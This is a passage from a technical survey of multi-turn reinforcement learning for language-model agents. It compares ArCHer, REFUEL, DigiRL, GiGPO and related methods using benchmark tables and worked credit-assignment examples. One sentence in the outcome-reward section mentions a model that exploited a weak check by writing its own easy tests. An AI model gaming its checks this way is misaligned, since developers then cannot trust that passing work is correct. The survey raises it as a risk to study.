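| ArCHer with its online policy update | −20 |

The online update failed completely because it rewards new replies that the critic overrates, and a model that can't play never gets the results that would correct those estimates. The adapted version trains only on recorded replies, each weighted by an exponential of its advantage. It also penalises underestimates in V more than overestimates, which moves V towards the value of the better replies in each state. Without this asymmetric penalty, the return was still −14.5.

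Filtered cloning used 1.4 fewer questions per game than plain cloning, and ArCHer used 1.3 fewer than filtered cloning. Selecting the best games therefore produced about half of the total gain.

### LMRL-Gym and the strength of simple methods

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) compared several such methods on eight tasks, using GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Five are games that isolate particular skills: a maze, a text-based navigation game, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. The other three are dialogues with a simulated partner: Twenty Questions, Guess My City and a negotiation between a car dealer and a buyer. Each task has recorded data for offline training and a simulator for online training and testing.

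The games' datasets include poor play to test *trajectory stitching*, which means combining good parts of different attempts. For example, one recorded run might go from a maze's entrance to the middle and get lost, while another starts near the middle and finds the exit. Filtered cloning would discard the failed run, but TD learning can pass the value of the exit back through the middle to the entrance, even though no recorded run covers the whole route.

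The maze and the navigation game also come in *partially observed* versions, which hide the player's location, so the model has to work it out from earlier turns.

The table gives normalised scores, where 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average in the recorded data and 100 is the maximum. "Observed returns" is a simple offline method that predicts the reward that followed each token in the recorded data, without bootstrapping.

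| Task | Filtered cloning, offline | Observed returns, offline | ILQL, offline | Filtered cloning, online | PPO, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 57.4 | 79.7 |
| Maze, location hidden | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 53.1 | 42.4 |
| Navigation | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 74.5 | 87.1 |
| Navigation, location hidden | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 68.4 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 84.2 |
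| Chess | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 36.2 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 55.2 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 31.6 | 49.9 |
| Car dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 50.5 |

ILQL nearly solved the maze, which is the clearest evidence that TD learning can combine parts of different attempts. PPO was far ahead on chess endgames, where playing new games helped. But simple filtered cloning matched or beat RL in several comparisons. Its online version outscored PPO on Wordle by 11 points. The offline version beat both ILQL and PPO at selling cars, beat PPO at Twenty Questions, and almost equalled PPO at Guess My City. No method scored higher at chess than the average recorded game.

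PPO's results might have improved with more data or better tuning. Abdulhai and colleagues gave it fewer than 100,000 samples and found its training unstable.

The observed-returns method beat ILQL by 4 to 13 points on all three dialogues. Both methods estimate values token by token, so that alone can't explain ILQL's lower scores. The results fit better with the idea that bootstrapping is hard across long chains of tokens. ArCHer shortens the chain by treating each reply as a single action. Learning from observed returns avoids bootstrapping, but the values then describe the players who produced the data, so the method can improve on those players by only one step.

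### What these small models can show today

Experiments with GPT-2 remain useful for comparing algorithms. They start from a weak policy, can be repeated many times with little compute, and show that a method can train a policy to gather information when only the outcome earns a reward. ArCHer also worked with Mistral 7B, which is about 70 times the size of the GPT-2 policy. The larger model learned faster than GPT-2 and needed no imitation stage, but it was tested only on the ten-word version of Twenty Questions.

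These results can't show how much of ArCHer's advantage would remain with a capable model on a long task. A model that already plays a game well has less need for a method that can learn the game from almost nothing. Given only a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 95.7 on the LMRL-Gym version of Twenty Questions, higher than every trained GPT-2. It probably had an advantage in that game because the data came from a related model, and it scored 0 at chess.

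The tasks have also grown longer. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents that can take 300 turns and use 128,000 tokens. An experiment with 20 short questions is weak evidence about whether a critic can judge progress partway through such a task, or whether the critic would be worth the computing time.

### REFUEL: values without a critic

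Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, agree that training should maximise the return of the whole conversation, but they object to the critic because a second large network uses a lot of memory and makes training less stable. Their method, REFUEL, gets the same information by comparing conversations that share a beginning.

Suppose the new policy should have a high Q-value without moving too far from the current policy π. If η controls how far it may move, the best choice is

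π′(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp(ηQ(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(s) is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply in a given state. Taking logarithms and subtracting one reply b from another reply a therefore removes it:

(1/η) · [ log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) − log(π′(b|s)/π(b|s)) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

REFUEL estimates the right side by having the model write two replies at the same point and continue the conversation to the end from each. A reward model scores both conversations, and on average the difference in scores equals the difference in Q-values. REFUEL then trains the policy by least squares so that the left side matches the difference in scores. It repeats the process with new conversations from the updated model.

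With the ambiguous Springfield request, asking has a Q-value of 0.95 and guessing has 0.5, a difference of 0.45. Half of all pairs would tie and guessing would do better in 2.5%, but least squares fits the average difference. With η = 2, one exact update multiplies the odds of asking by e^0.9, or about 2.5. A model that asked 10% of the time would then ask about 21% of the time.

Gao and colleagues prove that after T rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of a comparison policy by no more than a constant times

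H/√T + H√(CₛCₐε),

where H is the number of turns and ε is the average squared error of the regression. Cₛ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy and the training policy reach a state, and Cₐ is the same ratio for replies. If the comparison policy always asks and the model asks 1% of the time, Cₐ is at least 100, which makes the second term ten times as large. If the model never asks, the guarantee doesn't apply.

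#### The dialogue results

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model acting as the user. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the untrained model. They also tested variants that used the same regression update but differed in who wrote the earlier turns and which turns they trained on.

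| Earlier turns written by | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Last turn only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| The current model | Last turn only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Recorded data | Any turn, by the final score | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The current model (REFUEL) | Any turn, by the final score | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

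This comparison separates two of the choices that DigiRL's claim combined. Training in states that the model itself reached added 2.7 points, looking ahead to the end of the conversation added the same, and doing both added 5.1. With 500 test conversations, differences of 2.7 points could be due to chance, but each change alone also helped with DPO and with RLOO, a simple policy-gradient method, so the evidence that both help is fairly convincing.

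A simpler test used lists of user questions written in advance. On one of its two datasets, looking ahead from recorded conversations lowered the win rate from 70.4% to 34.4%, while REFUEL reached 79.6%. Looking ahead doesn't reliably help if the model trains in situations it wouldn't produce itself.

The REFUEL model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama on the fourth and fifth turns, but it lost on the first three and on average (56.6% to 61.2%). Gao and colleagues left out PPO because of the computing resources it requires, so the experiment doesn't show whether regression works better than a critic.

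### Learned critics in 2026

Developers still use learned critics, although methods without them, such as GRPO, have become more popular. *AgentOmnia*, for example, builds its 2026 training system on GRPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) says that a critic that scores every token has to be comparable in size to the model. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained an agent with a critic in *CAPO* (2026), updating the critic took 101 of the 190 seconds in each training iteration.

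Critics have an advantage over GRPO when attempts vary greatly in length. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so one long attempt may delay the rest. With a critic, each attempt can enter training as soon as it finishes. Hou and colleagues used this approach to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

In a controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, their method raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same stability fix reached 27.0%. The lead over GRPO is 14 issues out of 500, so it is suggestive at most. The critic clearly mattered within their method, though. When they replaced it with a running average of recent rewards, accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell from 74.8% to 55.3%.

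A new critic can also slow learning. Hou and colleagues trained theirs on a lot of data before RL began. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method without that stage and found that the critic's early predictions were worse than always guessing the average return. On mathematics problems answered in one turn, the critic method trailed GRPO by 9.9 points after 100 training steps and by 1.7 after 500. When the model could run Python over several turns, the critic method trailed by 6.0 points after 100 steps but led by 1.4 after 500. This fits the idea that critics help most on multi-turn tasks, but a lead of 1.4 points on 90 competition problems is weak evidence. To avoid the slow start, *Li²SAO* began with GRPO's comparisons and switched to the critic once its predictions became useful.

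Some of the computation a critic requires may be avoidable. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept only the first two of a critic's 28 layers. On ALFWorld, this cut the time spent on the critic from 152 seconds per step to about 20, and the agent's success rate rose. *SAPO* (2026) avoids a separate critic by using one model for both the policy and the values.

#### Tokens and replies again

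Recent experiments haven't settled whether the whole reply or the token is the better unit of action. With a 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop, Wang and colleagues found that learning values for whole replies scored higher than learning values for tokens, by 73.5 to 63.0 at a discount factor of γ = 0.95, but only by 74.8 to 73.7 with no discounting. At γ = 0.95 per token, a reward that arrives one 65-token reply later shrinks to about 4% of its size, so much of the token-level critic's disadvantage came from the discount. Zhou and colleagues had avoided this problem in their theorem by using a much weaker discount for each token.

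Hou and colleagues found the opposite on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, where token-level values gave 89.8% accuracy and the better of two turn-level versions gave 87.3%. But both turn-level versions computed a turn's value from predictions made while the model was writing the reply, or at its end. A baseline that already takes the reply into account hides part of the reply's effect. Wang and colleagues measured the value before the reply began, so the two results don't directly conflict.

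Chen and colleagues combined turn-level and token-level values. The advantage of the whole reply sets the average weight of its tokens, and a token-level critic adjusts the weights of individual tokens. On a box-pushing puzzle with a reward only for success, PPO succeeded 35.4% of the time with token-level values, 78.1% with turn-level values, and 84.9% with the combination. On WebShop, however, PPO did slightly better with token-level values than with turn-level values when both versions used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) still uses token-level PPO with a separate critic as one of its three standard methods. GRPO's successors use other methods to give turns different credit without a critic.

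The large replay buffer has been less widely adopted than the critic. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues train on fresh attempts. Hou and colleagues allow slightly older ones, but they exclude any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. The buffer is probably less common because new attempts are easy to collect in copies of a software environment or a simulated shop, whereas Zhou and colleagues were concerned with slow websites and human users. Their method still needed thousands of interactions, and they estimated that training with real people would have to work with about 100.

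## Whether a model's own flawed attempts can teach more than expert data

ArCHer keeps old, imperfect attempts in its replay buffer because they still contain evidence about the environment. DigiRL goes further and claims that a model's own imperfect attempts are better to train on than an expert's demonstrations. Imperfect attempts are useful because an expert who makes no mistakes never shows how to recover from one. But a weak model gets most things wrong, so training has to pick out the parts of its attempts worth copying.

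### Coverage and critical states

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked when RL on a fixed dataset can beat cloning on an equal amount of expert data. Their answer depends mostly on *coverage*, or how well the data include what the best policy would do. Let d\*(s,a) be the share of the best policy's turns in which it takes action a in state s, and let μ(s,a) be the share of the dataset with the same state and action. The coverage coefficient C\* is the smallest number for which

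d\*(s,a) ≤ C\* · μ(s,a)

holds for every state and action. Data from the best policy itself have C\* = 1. If an action accounts for 10% of the best policy's turns but only 2% of the data, C\* is at least 5. If the data never contain it, C\* is infinite. Bad actions in the data raise C\* only by taking up room that good ones could have filled.

The theory treats each state separately, with no generalisation between them, and assumes that the return is at most 1. Let S be the number of states, H the horizon and N the number of recorded turns. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of cloning is at most

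(C\* − 1)H/2 + SH/N,

and the regret of conservative offline RL is at most

√(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N.

"Conservative" means that the algorithm deliberately underestimates the value of actions that are rare in the data, so that the policy doesn't favor them on little evidence. More data shrinks the whole RL bound towards zero, but not the first term of the cloning bound, because a cloned policy reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes.

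RL loses this advantage when all the data comes from experts and the task has no special structure. Kumar and colleagues prove that in the worst case any offline method has a regret of order SH/N, which cloning achieves. All of that regret comes from states missing from the demonstrations, where RL has no more information than cloning about which action to take.

In a *critical state*, only a few actions keep the task on track. In a non-critical state, many actions are nearly as good as the best one, and the rewards make the bad ones easy to identify. For example, a robot can cross an open room in many ways but has to line up with a narrow doorway. In tasks where a trajectory contains only about one critical state on average, offline RL can match or beat cloning on near-expert data, because cloning trains the model to reproduce the expert's exact choice even where that choice hardly matters.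 However, the proof requires the data to include every action a minimum number of times in every state, which expert data rarely do.

### Noisy data and the way back

The stronger argument for flawed data is that it can reduce covariate shift. When an expert sometimes acts at random, the data includes states the expert would not usually reach. Some of these runs fail, which shows what to avoid, and others recover. Offline RL can learn from both kinds because it uses the rewards, and it can combine parts of different runs, whereas behavioral cloning would copy the random actions along with the good ones.

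Kumar and colleagues express this as a coverage condition. For some number b, any action that makes up at least b/H of the best policy's turns must make up at least b of the data. The regret of offline RL is then at most of order

√(H/bN) + H/(bN) + √b + C\*S/N.

For b near √H/N, this bound grows as √H, whereas the bound for cloning expert data grows as H. This is their theoretical reason to prefer RL on noisy data to cloning expert data when tasks are long.

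If the return is at most 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so a bound of order √H describes a rate of growth but does not limit the loss any further. This weakens the comparison. Better coverage makes the bound informative. With H = 100, a million recorded turns, 10,000 states, C\* = 2 and b = 0.01, the bound is about 0.23, compared with 1 for cloning expert data.

N also counts single turns. If each of n demonstrations has H turns, then N = nH and the cloning bound becomes S/n, which doesn't depend on the horizon. This is consistent with the result from Foster and colleagues, and the bound grows with H only when longer tasks leave a developer with fewer demonstrations. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues also assumes that training minimises the loss exactly, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this isn't possible for policy classes like neural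 networks.

### A robot arm and a drawer

The experiments are better evidence than the bounds. In one set, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, and in some versions it first had to clear an obstruction. It received a reward only for complete success. Kumar and colleagues used a script to collect 5,000 expert trajectories per task, discarding its failures. They then collected 5,000 more from a noisy version of the script, which succeeded at the drawer tasks only 40–50% of the time. Their offline RL method was conservative Q-learning (CQL).

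| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object out of the way first | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

In the last task, replacing cloning with RL on the same expert data added 9 points, and replacing the expert data with noisy data added another 62, so most of the gain came with the change of data. The comparison doesn't include cloning on the noisy data, so it can't show how much of that gain depended on RL. The noise was also fairly benign, because the underlying script could already do the task and its errors stayed close to a working solution. There may be much less to learn from a weak language model's failures.

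Offline RL also needed careful tuning. Before tuning, CQL on expert data succeeded 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3% of the time on the three tasks, about the same as cloning or worse. Kumar and colleagues tuned it using only the recorded data, by checking the learned values for signs of overfitting or underfitting and adjusting the networks. Even then, cloning did better on some tasks with expert data, including opening a door with a simulated hand (86.3% to 79.1%) and two of seven Atari games.

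Imitation learning, like RL, can use flawed demonstrations. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), imitation guided by written critiques consistently matched or beat several kinds of offline RL on control tasks. The RL methods received only numerical rewards converted from those critiques, and the conversion may have lost information. Still, a learner may not need a value function if it has another way to judge each action.

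### How DigiRL uses its attempts

Bai and colleagues began with AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had already learned from human demonstrations in the Android in the Wild dataset. They used two groups of tasks from it. In the General tasks, the agent has 10 turns to find information or do something basic in an app, such as finding out what is on the menu at Burger King. In the Web Shopping tasks, it has 20 turns and goes to one of five online shops, often to search for a product and select the first result. The agent can tap or swipe anywhere on the screen, type text and press buttons such as Back.

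The emulated phones connected to live websites. Pages loaded halfway, adverts popped up, search results changed order, and some sites no longer looked as they had in the demonstrations. Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the reward by judging whether each screenshot showed a completed task. Its verdicts differed from human judgements 2.8% of the time on average.

In the offline stage, the cloned model makes about 500 attempts, and training on these gives it a better start. In the online stage, it makes about 1,000 more while training continues. Two value functions help select what it learns from. Both learn, without bootstrapping, to predict whether recorded attempts end in success or failure.

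The *task curriculum* scores each attempt by r − V(instruction), where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and V is the value function that takes only the instruction as input. A success scores 0.9 if the task's predicted success rate was 10%, but only 0.1 if it was 90%. Training keeps the highest-scoring attempts, which stops easy tasks from dominating.

The *step-level advantage* uses the other value function, which also sees the screen. If k turns remain after the current one, the advantage is

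A = λᵏr + (1 − λᵏr) · (V(s′) − V(s)),

with λ = 0.5. (The last turn has a small extra term for its reward.) Close to the end of a successful attempt, the outcome counts for a lot. Ten turns earlier, λᵏ is about 0.001, and the advantage is almost entirely the change in predicted success from one screen to the next. The formula is a compromise, because the outcome is a noisy guide to early turns and the value function may be wrong.

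*Hard filtering* then keeps only the turns whose advantage is above 1/H, all with full weight. Suppose that ten turns before the end of a successful shopping attempt, a wrong tap lowers the predicted success from 0.5 to 0.3, and pressing Back restores it. With the threshold at 0.05, training drops the wrong tap, which has an advantage of about −0.2, and keeps the Back press, which has about +0.2. The model therefore practises the recovery but not the mistake. In effect, DigiRL is filtered cloning that filters individual turns as well as whole attempts.

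The policy learns mostly from "sub-optimal data" in the sense of successful attempts that contain mistakes, while complete failures mainly teach the value functions. Since the predicted success rate lies between 0 and 1, the curriculum never scores a failure above a success, and it selects failures only when there are too few successes to fill the quota. In the fully offline experiments, the policy trained only on successful attempts.

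### Where the 49.5 points came from

The table shows success rates on 96 test tasks from each group.

| Training | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning human demonstrations | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Filtered cloning, offline | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered cloning, offline then online | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL, offline then online | 71.9% | 67.2% |

Filtered cloning and DigiRL used the same tasks, the same starting model and similar amounts of new data, between about 1,300 and 1,600 of the model's own attempts. The 17.7% cloning score is the starting model's score without any new data. The rise from 17.7% to 67.2% therefore compares a model before and after extra training, not two sources of data.

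On Web Shopping, filtered cloning on attempts collected before training accounts for 28.1 points of the rise. Collecting about two-thirds of the attempts during training adds 12.0, and switching from filtered cloning to DigiRL adds the last 9.4. On General tasks, the figures are 36.1, 10.8 and 10.4. So about four-fifths of the gain came from filtered cloning, which needs only the model's own attempts and a check on whether each one succeeded.

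Online DigiRL also uses the curriculum, so the remaining fifth can't all be attributed to credit assignment. The offline version has no curriculum and is therefore a better test of the turn-level filter, which added 12.1 points on General tasks and nothing on Web Shopping. In separate tests on Web Shopping, Bai and colleagues found that the curriculum made learning about 25% faster and that step-level advantages improved efficiency by about 12%. A lead of 9.4 points is only nine of the 96 test tasks, and each online method was run only twice, though DigiRL led by a similar amount on both groups of tasks.

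The experiment also didn't include a clone given about 1,500 *new* expert demonstrations on the same live websites, which would have tested the claim most directly. The original demonstrations were old, while the model's attempts used the sites more or less as they were at the time. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the data being more recent, rather than from the model having produced it.

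Bai and colleagues also tested whether the age of the data matters. They trained an agent with DigiRL on attempts from 1 to 3 June, then froze one copy and kept training another on new attempts from 7 to 11 June. The frozen copy gradually got worse, while the other held its level. Both had learned from their own attempts, so the decline reflects the age of the data rather than its source. Fresh demonstrations might also have prevented this, but people would have to keep recording them, whereas the agent can collect its own attempts without help.

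The best evidence that the attempts taught something the demonstrations lacked is that, when people classified the agents' failures, the most consistent improvement was in recovering from mistakes. On one task, the cloned agent opened voice input by accident and stayed there until it ran out of turns, while the DigiRL agent recovered from similar mistakes. The DigiRL agent's successful attempts at General tasks were also shorter, as one would expect from a filter that drops wasted turns. They averaged 4.4 and 5.0 turns in its two runs, compared with 6.6 and 6.1 for filtered cloning.

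### Learning from consequences without a reward

DigiRL depends on an evaluator that can recognise success, and many real tasks don't have one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* does without a reward. At each state in an expert's trajectory, the model tries several actions the expert didn't take and records what happens. There are two ways to use the results:

- **Implicit world modelling.** The model learns to predict what the environment will return after each action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual.
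- **Self-reflection.** The model compares the results of the expert's action and the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

Both methods beat cloning with all three models in all eight environments. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, world modelling raised success on WebShop from 47.3% to 58.6%, and self-reflection raised success on travel planning from 17.2% to 32.2%. Gains on search questions were much smaller, between 0.6 and 3.3 points.

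All methods used the same number of training updates but different data. On ALFWorld, 21,031 expert actions became 189,279 examples for world modelling. A more useful comparison used fewer demonstrations. On WebShop, training on one-eighth of the demonstrations plus the model's own experiments beat cloning the full set, and on ALFWorld half the demonstrations were enough to do so. The model's own experience replaced much of the expert data in these tests, although the expert still supplied every starting state and the action to copy.

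The gains don't seem to come from extra reasoning text alone. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any outcomes, training on them lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Using DPO to train the model to prefer the expert's action over the alternatives reached 53.1% before training collapsed. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) also turns expert trajectories into preferences between actions, and it improved small agents beyond imitation in three settings, so the collapse may be due to the implementation.

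In the *Early Experience* experiments, the model strays from the expert's path by only one action, so it learns what a wrong click does but not how to recover after five of them. Even so, the same Llama model improved from 63.3% to 78.1% on ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution.

ALFWorld also allows a rough comparison of demonstrations with full attempts. GRPO without demonstrations brought the three models to between 77.6% and 83.6%, cloning alone to between 78.1% and 80.5%, and cloning followed by GRPO to between 91.4% and 93.8%. Demonstrations and attempts were about equally useful on their own, at least in the amounts used, and combining them worked much better.

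### Useful steps in an expert's failures

Flawed attempts can also come from the expert. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, where the expert, GPT-4, solved only about 35% of the training tasks. Developers usually discard the failed trajectories, but Lan and colleagues noticed that these often contained good moves. For example, when nothing on the first page of results fitted the request, GPT-4 would click through to the next page, then fail for some other reason. The student, which had learned mostly from easy tasks, would pick an unsuitable product instead.

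Their method identifies the expert's useful steps by letting the student take over. After cloning the expert's successes, the student attempts each task from the beginning and from five evenly spaced points along each expert trajectory. If it fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's steps up to that point were useful, and the student trains on those steps and its own successful ending. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert's steps between them did harm. If the student then succeeds from a still later point, it trains on the steps that repaired the damage but not on those that caused it.

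| Training data | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All expert trajectories | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Expert successes | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| Expert successes and the student's own successes | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| The same, with useful steps from expert failures | 58.4% | 68.5% |

The last two methods both ran six attempts per task in each round, so the extra 5 or 6 points don't come from more attempts. The gain suggests that learning from its own successes limits a model, because it mostly succeeds at what it can already do. DigiRL's curriculum addresses the same bias by prioritizing rare successes, but it can't help with a task the model never completes, while an expert's partial progress can.

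Adding trajectories from GPT-3.5, a weaker and much cheaper expert, raised the WebShop score to 62.0%, although this version also used 11 attempts per task. The method needs an environment that can restart from any recorded state, which a simulated shop can do but a live website usually can't.

Copying whole failures lowered scores here by 9.2 points on WebShop and 8 on ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory. On a quarter of the WebShop data it made no difference, as with the unverified coding trajectories of Shen and colleagues. In single-turn reasoning, however, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that adding solutions with wrong final answers to supervised training improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problems. They point out that such solutions often contain valid intermediate steps.

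Another option is to keep the failed run and change its goal. *AgentHER* (2026) writes a new instruction that the run would have satisfied. For example, if an agent was asked for a lamp under $50 and bought one for $80, its run is a good demonstration of buying a lamp under $100. The run becomes training data only if two language models agree that it fits the new instruction.

The source of the failed attempts may also matter. *ReflectRL* (2026) reports that models benefited far more from reflecting on a stronger model's failed attempts than on their own failures or a weaker model's. This is some evidence against the view that a model learns best from its own mistakes. A model's own attempts show the states it tends to reach, but a stronger model's failures may contain ideas that the model being trained would not have had.

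### Comparisons with equal data

None of these language-agent experiments trains one copy of a model on expert trajectories and another on the same number of the model's own. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) comes closer, in simulated robotics. An agent directed a robot through whole tasks. The researchers then trained one copy of a robot-control model on a selection of the resulting runs and another on the same number of expert demonstrations.

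| Tasks and runs per task | Training data | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 30 runs each | Expert demonstrations | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 50 tasks, 30 runs each | Selected system runs | 55.4% | 54.2% |
| 30 tasks, 60 runs each | Expert demonstrations | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| 30 tasks, 60 runs each | Selected system runs | 69.7% | 64.7% |

With 10 test attempts per task, all of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The system's selected attempts were about as useful as an expert's. The researchers had already selected these attempts, and the agent helped to produce them, so they weren't flawed attempts in DigiRL's sense. But even if selected runs are only as good as demonstrations, a developer who can collect them automatically may still get better results by collecting more. In this experiment, doubling the number of runs per task came with a much larger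 change in success than switching their source, although the second comparison also used fewer tasks.

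## Whether each turn needs its own credit

DigiRL got most of its gain from checking whether each attempt succeeded, and less from judging individual turns. Many developers now judge only the whole attempt. GRPO, the usual way to train an agent without a critic, gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. Several recent methods try to credit turns separately without a critic, but their results are more mixed than their headline gains suggest.

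### One score for the whole attempt

When GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, every turn in attempt i, which has return Rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. The mean return is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the success gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempt, including any wasted turns, and lowers the probability of everything in the other three. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

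Now suppose that in one of the failed attempts, a travel agent finds the right flight, picks the right fare and then books the wrong date. GRPO gives all three turns −0.58. If we knew the chance of success before and after each turn, we could do better by crediting each turn with the change it caused. Say the chance was 0.25 before the first turn, 0.50 before the second, 0.75 before the third and 0 after it. The credits are then +0.25, +0.25 and −0.75. They add up to −0.25, which is the attempt's return minus the average return. Turn-level credit divides this total among the turns, while GRPO rescales it and gives the full result to each one.

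### The case for outcome reward alone

The errors from penalising good turns in failed attempts cancel out over enough attempts. In the example, attempts that begin by finding the right flight succeed half the time. Before GRPO rescales the numbers, that first turn gets +0.75 in the successes and −0.25 in the failures, so its average is +0.25, the same as its turn-level credit. On later turns, the average also includes a bonus for having reached a good state, but every action in that state gets the same bonus, so it doesn't favour any of them.

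The drawback is noise, because outcomes vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 16 attempts therefore has a standard error of 0.125, which makes an effect of 0.25 just detectable. Detecting a turn that changes the chance of success by one percentage point equally clearly takes about 10,000 attempts. Whether outcome reward is enough therefore depends on how much single turns affect success and how many attempts it is practical to run.

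Outcome reward has practical advantages too. It needs only a check on the result, not a critic, labelled steps or a judge. A model can't earn it just by doing more, for example by making extra searches. The model can still exploit a weak check, as the one that wrote its own easy tests did, but each added turn reward gives it something else to exploit. Outcome reward also leaves the model free to solve a task in a way the developer didn't think of.

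Some of the best evidence that individual turns don't need their own rewards comes from a paper that argues for such rewards, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2026). Wei, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia for up to four turns. With PPO and a reward only for a correct final answer, the model averaged 43.2% across seven datasets. StepSearch and PPR, two PPO methods that reward individual turns, averaged 37.3% and 39.3%, although the PPR figure comes from that method's own paper and the set-ups may differ.

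PPO's critic, like ArCHer's, spreads the final reward over the turns, so the result supports using an outcome reward but doesn't show that every turn can safely get the same credit. With the same reward and no critic, GRPO averaged only 35.1%, though its training was unstable in this set-up.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same place, such as a particular room or page of search results. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats to compare what the model did next. Their method, GiGPO, collects every turn in the group that started from the same environment state and computes

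A\_state = (Rₜ − mean(Rₜ)) / F,

where Rₜ is the discounted return from that turn onwards, the mean covers all the turns collected for that state, and F is either their standard deviation or simply 1. The advantage used in training is

A = A\_attempt + ω · A\_state,

where A\_attempt is the score for the whole attempt, as in GRPO, and ω is 1 in the experiments.

In an invented example, a shopping agent clicks the wrong product on turn 2, goes back, clicks the right one on turn 4 and completes the purchase on turn 6. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" on the same results and eventually fails. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the returns are 0.81 for the wrong product, 0.90 for the right one and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean of 0.57 gives +0.24, +0.33 and −0.57. The three clicks are in the correct order, but the wrong product still gets almost three-quarters as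 much credit as the right one because the agent recovered from the mistake.

GiGPO requires no extra attempts, and its calculations added only 0.54 seconds to training iterations of about 363 seconds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and F = 1, it succeeded on 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and on 67.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 56.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were 12.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and 9.1 on WebShop. All of these figures are averages over three runs.

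Setting F to 1, instead of the group's standard deviation, helped on some of the harder tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which almost all attempts succeed or almost all fail. In GRPO, for example, a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas each success gets +1 if half the attempts succeed.

#### Where the comparison goes wrong

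GiGPO scores an action by what happened afterwards in one attempt, and much of that may have nothing to do with the action. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop. Two attempts reach the same product page and both correctly choose the "three meat" flavour. One finishes in 8 steps, while the other goes on to browse more pages and finishes in 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

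In an ALFWorld example, the task is to cool a pot, but in four attempts the model washes it in the sink instead. One of these attempts later succeeds, so GiGPO gives its useless washing +4.13. AdaStep keeps GiGPO's comparison but multiplies it by an estimate of how much of the variation in returns comes from the choice of action. This changes the credit for the two flavour clicks to +1.07 and +0.35, and for the useless washing to +0.86. The paper reports gains of up to 9.36 points over GiGPO, with about 1% more time spent computing credit.

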